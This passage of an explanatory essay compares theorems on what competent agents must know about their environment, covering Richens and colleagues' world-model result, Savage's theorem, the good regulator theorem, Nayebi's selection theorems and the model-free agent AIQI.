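The procedure would also require too many questions to be practical outside a small environment. Even this one has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transition probabilities. With 100 tries per goal and a search that halves the range of k each time, each probability takes about seven questions, so all of them take about 14,000. Richens and colleagues hope that better versions could help people check the plans of AI systems that understand their environment better than their supervisors do.

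### What short-sighted agents escape

An agent needs much less knowledge if all its goals end with its next step. Suppose it has to choose between two doors, and each goal is to be in one of certain rooms a step later. It only has to know which door is better for each set of rooms. If both doors lead to the same rooms with the same probabilities, every choice is optimal whatever those probabilities are, so any pattern of choices is compatible with any value of a given probability. Richens and colleagues use this argument to prove that observing an optimal agent of this kind cannot put any bound on a transition probability.

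In the betting arguments, a single step is enough to reveal a probability, because a ticket with an adjustable price compares rain with a known amount of money. A one-step goal only compares one uncertain event with another, so it provides no such scale. Long goals provide one by requiring the agent to compare the frequency of an event with a number that the questioner picks.

### Savage's theorem and the good regulator

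Richens and colleagues point out that Savage's theorem can assign probabilities and utilities to an agent that has learned nothing. Even a policy that picks every action at random may be represented this way. The theorem also requires the agent's ranking of all acts, while a policy shows only which act the agent ranks first. The same comparison can be made with the 2011 theorem.

The new procedure can also recover an agent's beliefs. If the agent is nearly optimal according to its own model, rather than in the real environment, the same questions reveal that model with the same error bound. The agent needs far fewer opinions than completeness requires. But the procedure assumes that the agent has a model, which Savage's work and the 2011 theorem were meant to derive.

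A closer precursor is the good regulator theorem of 1970, in which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby argued that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. According to Richens and colleagues, the theorem proves much less. Under strong assumptions, a regulator that makes the results as predictable as possible must respond to each state with a fixed action, and Conant and Ashby interpret this set of responses as a model. A regulator that does the same thing in every state also qualifies, so a heater that is always on could be a model of a house.

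### When the agent doesn't see everything

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves several "selection theorems", John Wentworth's term for results about the internal structure that good performance selects for. The theorems cover agents that randomise, and they require the agent to do well only on average over a set of tests.

The proofs turn each test into a bet between an event and its opposite. If the more likely side has probability 1/2 + m and the agent picks the other side with probability w, its regret, the fraction by which its chance of success falls short of the best possible, is

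w · 4m / (1 + 2m).

If an agent bets on an event with probability 0.8 and picks the wrong side a fraction w of the time, its regret is 0.75w, so a regret of 0.03 means that it picks the wrong side 4% of the time. For an event with probability 0.51, the regret is below 0.04 even if the agent is always wrong. An agent can therefore perform well while picking the wrong side of nearly even bets, but it must usually pick the right side when one side is clearly better.

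An average standard is easier to meet but reveals less. Suppose p is 0.30 and the agent acts as if it were 0.31. With 10,000 tries, it chooses the wrong branch for the 100 values of k from 3,000 to 3,099 and the right one for the other 9,901, so its average regret is below 1%. The requirement of Richens and colleagues would expose this mistake, because at k = 3,099 the chosen branch has less than a 2% chance of success. Longer goals therefore shrink only part of Nayebi's bound on the error, and the rest is proportional to the average regret.

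The main advance concerns agents that see only part of the environment's state. Different hidden mechanisms can produce the same observations, so tests of behaviour cannot in general recover the hidden transition probabilities. Nayebi instead asks what the agent must know about future observations. In each test, the agent bets on whether a given series of actions will produce a result in a given set.

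Simple bets of this kind don't reveal probabilities. Suppose a hidden switch determines whether the agent will see only zeros or only ones from now on, and the probability of zeros is 0.6 in one environment and 0.9 in another. The best bet on every test is the same in both environments. A questioner can tell the environments apart by letting the agent choose between the test and a lottery with a known chance of winning. With ten lotteries, whose chances run from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.1, an optimal agent prefers the test to six of them in the first environment and to nine in the second. In general, with K evenly spaced lotteries and average regret r, the mean squared error in the estimated probability is at most 2r + 1/(4K²). For K = 10 and r = 0.005, the typical error is at most about 0.11.

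These tests can be a single step long, so some one-step tests require even a short-sighted agent to have a model, though the one-step goals of Richens and colleagues, which have no scale, do not.

Another theorem shows that low average regret requires a memory that distinguishes certain histories. Suppose two histories end with the same observation, but an event has probability 0.8 after one and 0.2 after the other. An agent whose memory doesn't distinguish them must bet the same way after both, and its regret averages 0.75/2 = 0.375 over the two. Low average regret over many such pairs therefore rules out this kind of forgetting. Nayebi also shows that an agent must keep track of lasting changes in its situation that reverse which bets are best, and compares the variables that track them to emotions. The comparison is loose, because the theorem only requires the information to be in memory.

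None of these tests can reveal what an agent believes would have happened if it had acted differently. In one of Nayebi's examples, a fair coin decides whether the next state is 0 or 1, whatever the agent does. In another, the coin decides whether the next state copies the agent's action or is its opposite. In both, each action leads to each state with probability 1/2, so any given policy does as well in one as in the other. The examples differ only in what the other action would have led to with the same coin flip. The full 2011 axioms required the robot choosing between the hall and the kitchen to have beliefs of this kind, but an agent can be competent without them.

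### A universal agent that predicts only its own return

At almost the same time, *A Model-Free Universal AI* presented an agent that seems to contradict all this. AIXI predicts percepts and plans with the predictions. The new agent, AIQI, predicts only its own return, which is its discounted total of future rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. At each step it does the following:

1. For each available action, it predicts the return over the next H steps, rounded down to a multiple of 1/M.
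2. It takes the action with the highest expected return, except that with a small probability τ it picks an action at random.
3. It updates a mixture of return predictors, in which the ones that predicted earlier returns well gain weight.

The third step is awkward because the agent learns the return for a time step only H time steps later. AIQI therefore rotates among N separate mixtures, with N at least H. With N = 4, one mixture handles time steps 1, 5, 9 and so on, and each return is known before that mixture is used again.

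The theorem is that, with probability 1, AIQI's value eventually stays within any chosen margin ε of the best possible value from its current history. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, it is enough to explore at random in one step out of 1,000, round returns to thousandths, predict 66 steps ahead and use 104 mixtures. The essential condition, called a grain of truth, is that every mixture contains the true distribution of AIQI's returns. That distribution depends on AIQI's own policy, and so on the mixtures. A reflective oracle makes it possible to meet this condition, as it does for reflective AIXI.

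Self-AIXI could get stuck on a safe reward because it underestimated its own future skill. The same method of proof shows that if Self-AIXI also explores at random, it comes within a chosen margin of the optimum. This result doesn't require the disputed assumption about its self-model.

A computable version of AIQI earned more reward than a computable approximation of AIXI in the same computing time on a biased form of rock-paper-scissors, a simplified poker game and a search on a 4×4 grid, because it doesn't spend time on planning. The approximation of AIXI can play these games optimally, but only with far more computation. The AIQI version used N = H, which is fewer mixtures than the theorem requires.

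### Is AIQI a counterexample?

AIQI shows that an agent can be nearly optimal in every environment of a very large class without calculating with an explicit model. Richens and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They prove that a model can be recovered from the agent's policy, but say this doesn't mean the agent uses the model to plan. Their statement that there is no model-free path to general agents is about what an agent must learn.

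The two results also concern different kinds of generality. AIQI can adapt to many environments but has one fixed source of reward, whereas Richens and colleagues consider one environment and many goals. The policy of an agent with a single reward may reveal very little about its environment. For example, if lever A always gives the maximum reward, the best policy is to keep pulling A whatever lever B does, so the policy reveals nothing about B.

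A construction that is in neither paper connects the two. Suppose each episode begins by showing AIQI one of the two-branch goals about a transition with p = 0.3, and ends with a reward of 1 if AIQI has achieved it. If AIQI has a grain of truth and a small enough margin ε, it learns that for ten tries and k = 2, starting with a succeeds 38% of the time and starting with b 62%. It switches to a at k = 3, from which we can infer that p is about 0.3. AIQI has no variable for p, but its predicted returns contain the same information. Some of the return predictors in its mixture may be programs that simulate the environment, so the term "model-free" fits AIQI's formula but may not fit everything inside it.

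Whether the model is explicit can still affect behaviour. Suppose AIQI only watches while another agent acts. In each episode, taking action 1 at every step gives a reward of 1, starting with action 1 and then deviating gives 0, and starting with any other action gives 0.2. After starting with action 1, the other agent keeps taking it to the end only 10% of the time. AIQI learns that starting with action 1 yields 0.1 on average, so it prefers to start with another action. An agent that had learned the rules could work out that taking action 1 at every step gives 1. *A Model-Free Universal AI* uses an example of this form to prove that AIQI, unlike AIXI, can fail to learn good behaviour from another agent's history.

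The premises compare as follows:

| Result | Preferences | Competence | Environment | Recovered from behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2011 axioms | Consistent opinions on every bet | Not assumed | Any with finitely many outcomes, in the basic theorem | A prior belief, true or false |
| World-model theorem of 2025 | No axioms | A minimum success rate on every goal up to some depth | Finite, fully observed, without traps | The true transition probabilities, approximately |
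| Selection theorem with lotteries, 2026 | No axioms | Low average regret on the tests | Finite, partly hidden | The true probabilities of the tested observations, approximately |
| AIQI, 2026 | Maximises one reward | Proved from a grain of truth | Any that meets the grain-of-truth condition | Not necessarily anything |

An agent can satisfy the first row but not the second. For example, AIXI with a dogmatic prior about lever A has an explicit model and consistent preferences, but the model is false, and the agent would fail at any goal that requires pulling B.

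Conversely, an agent can violate the 2011 axioms even though its choices show that p is roughly 0.2. With δ = 0.5, it may start with a at k = 2 and with b at k = 3. It then bets on "at most 2 successes" over "more than 2", but on "more than 3" over "at most 3". If it strictly prefers both of its choices, no probabilities can justify them, because "at most 3" is at least as likely as "at most 2".
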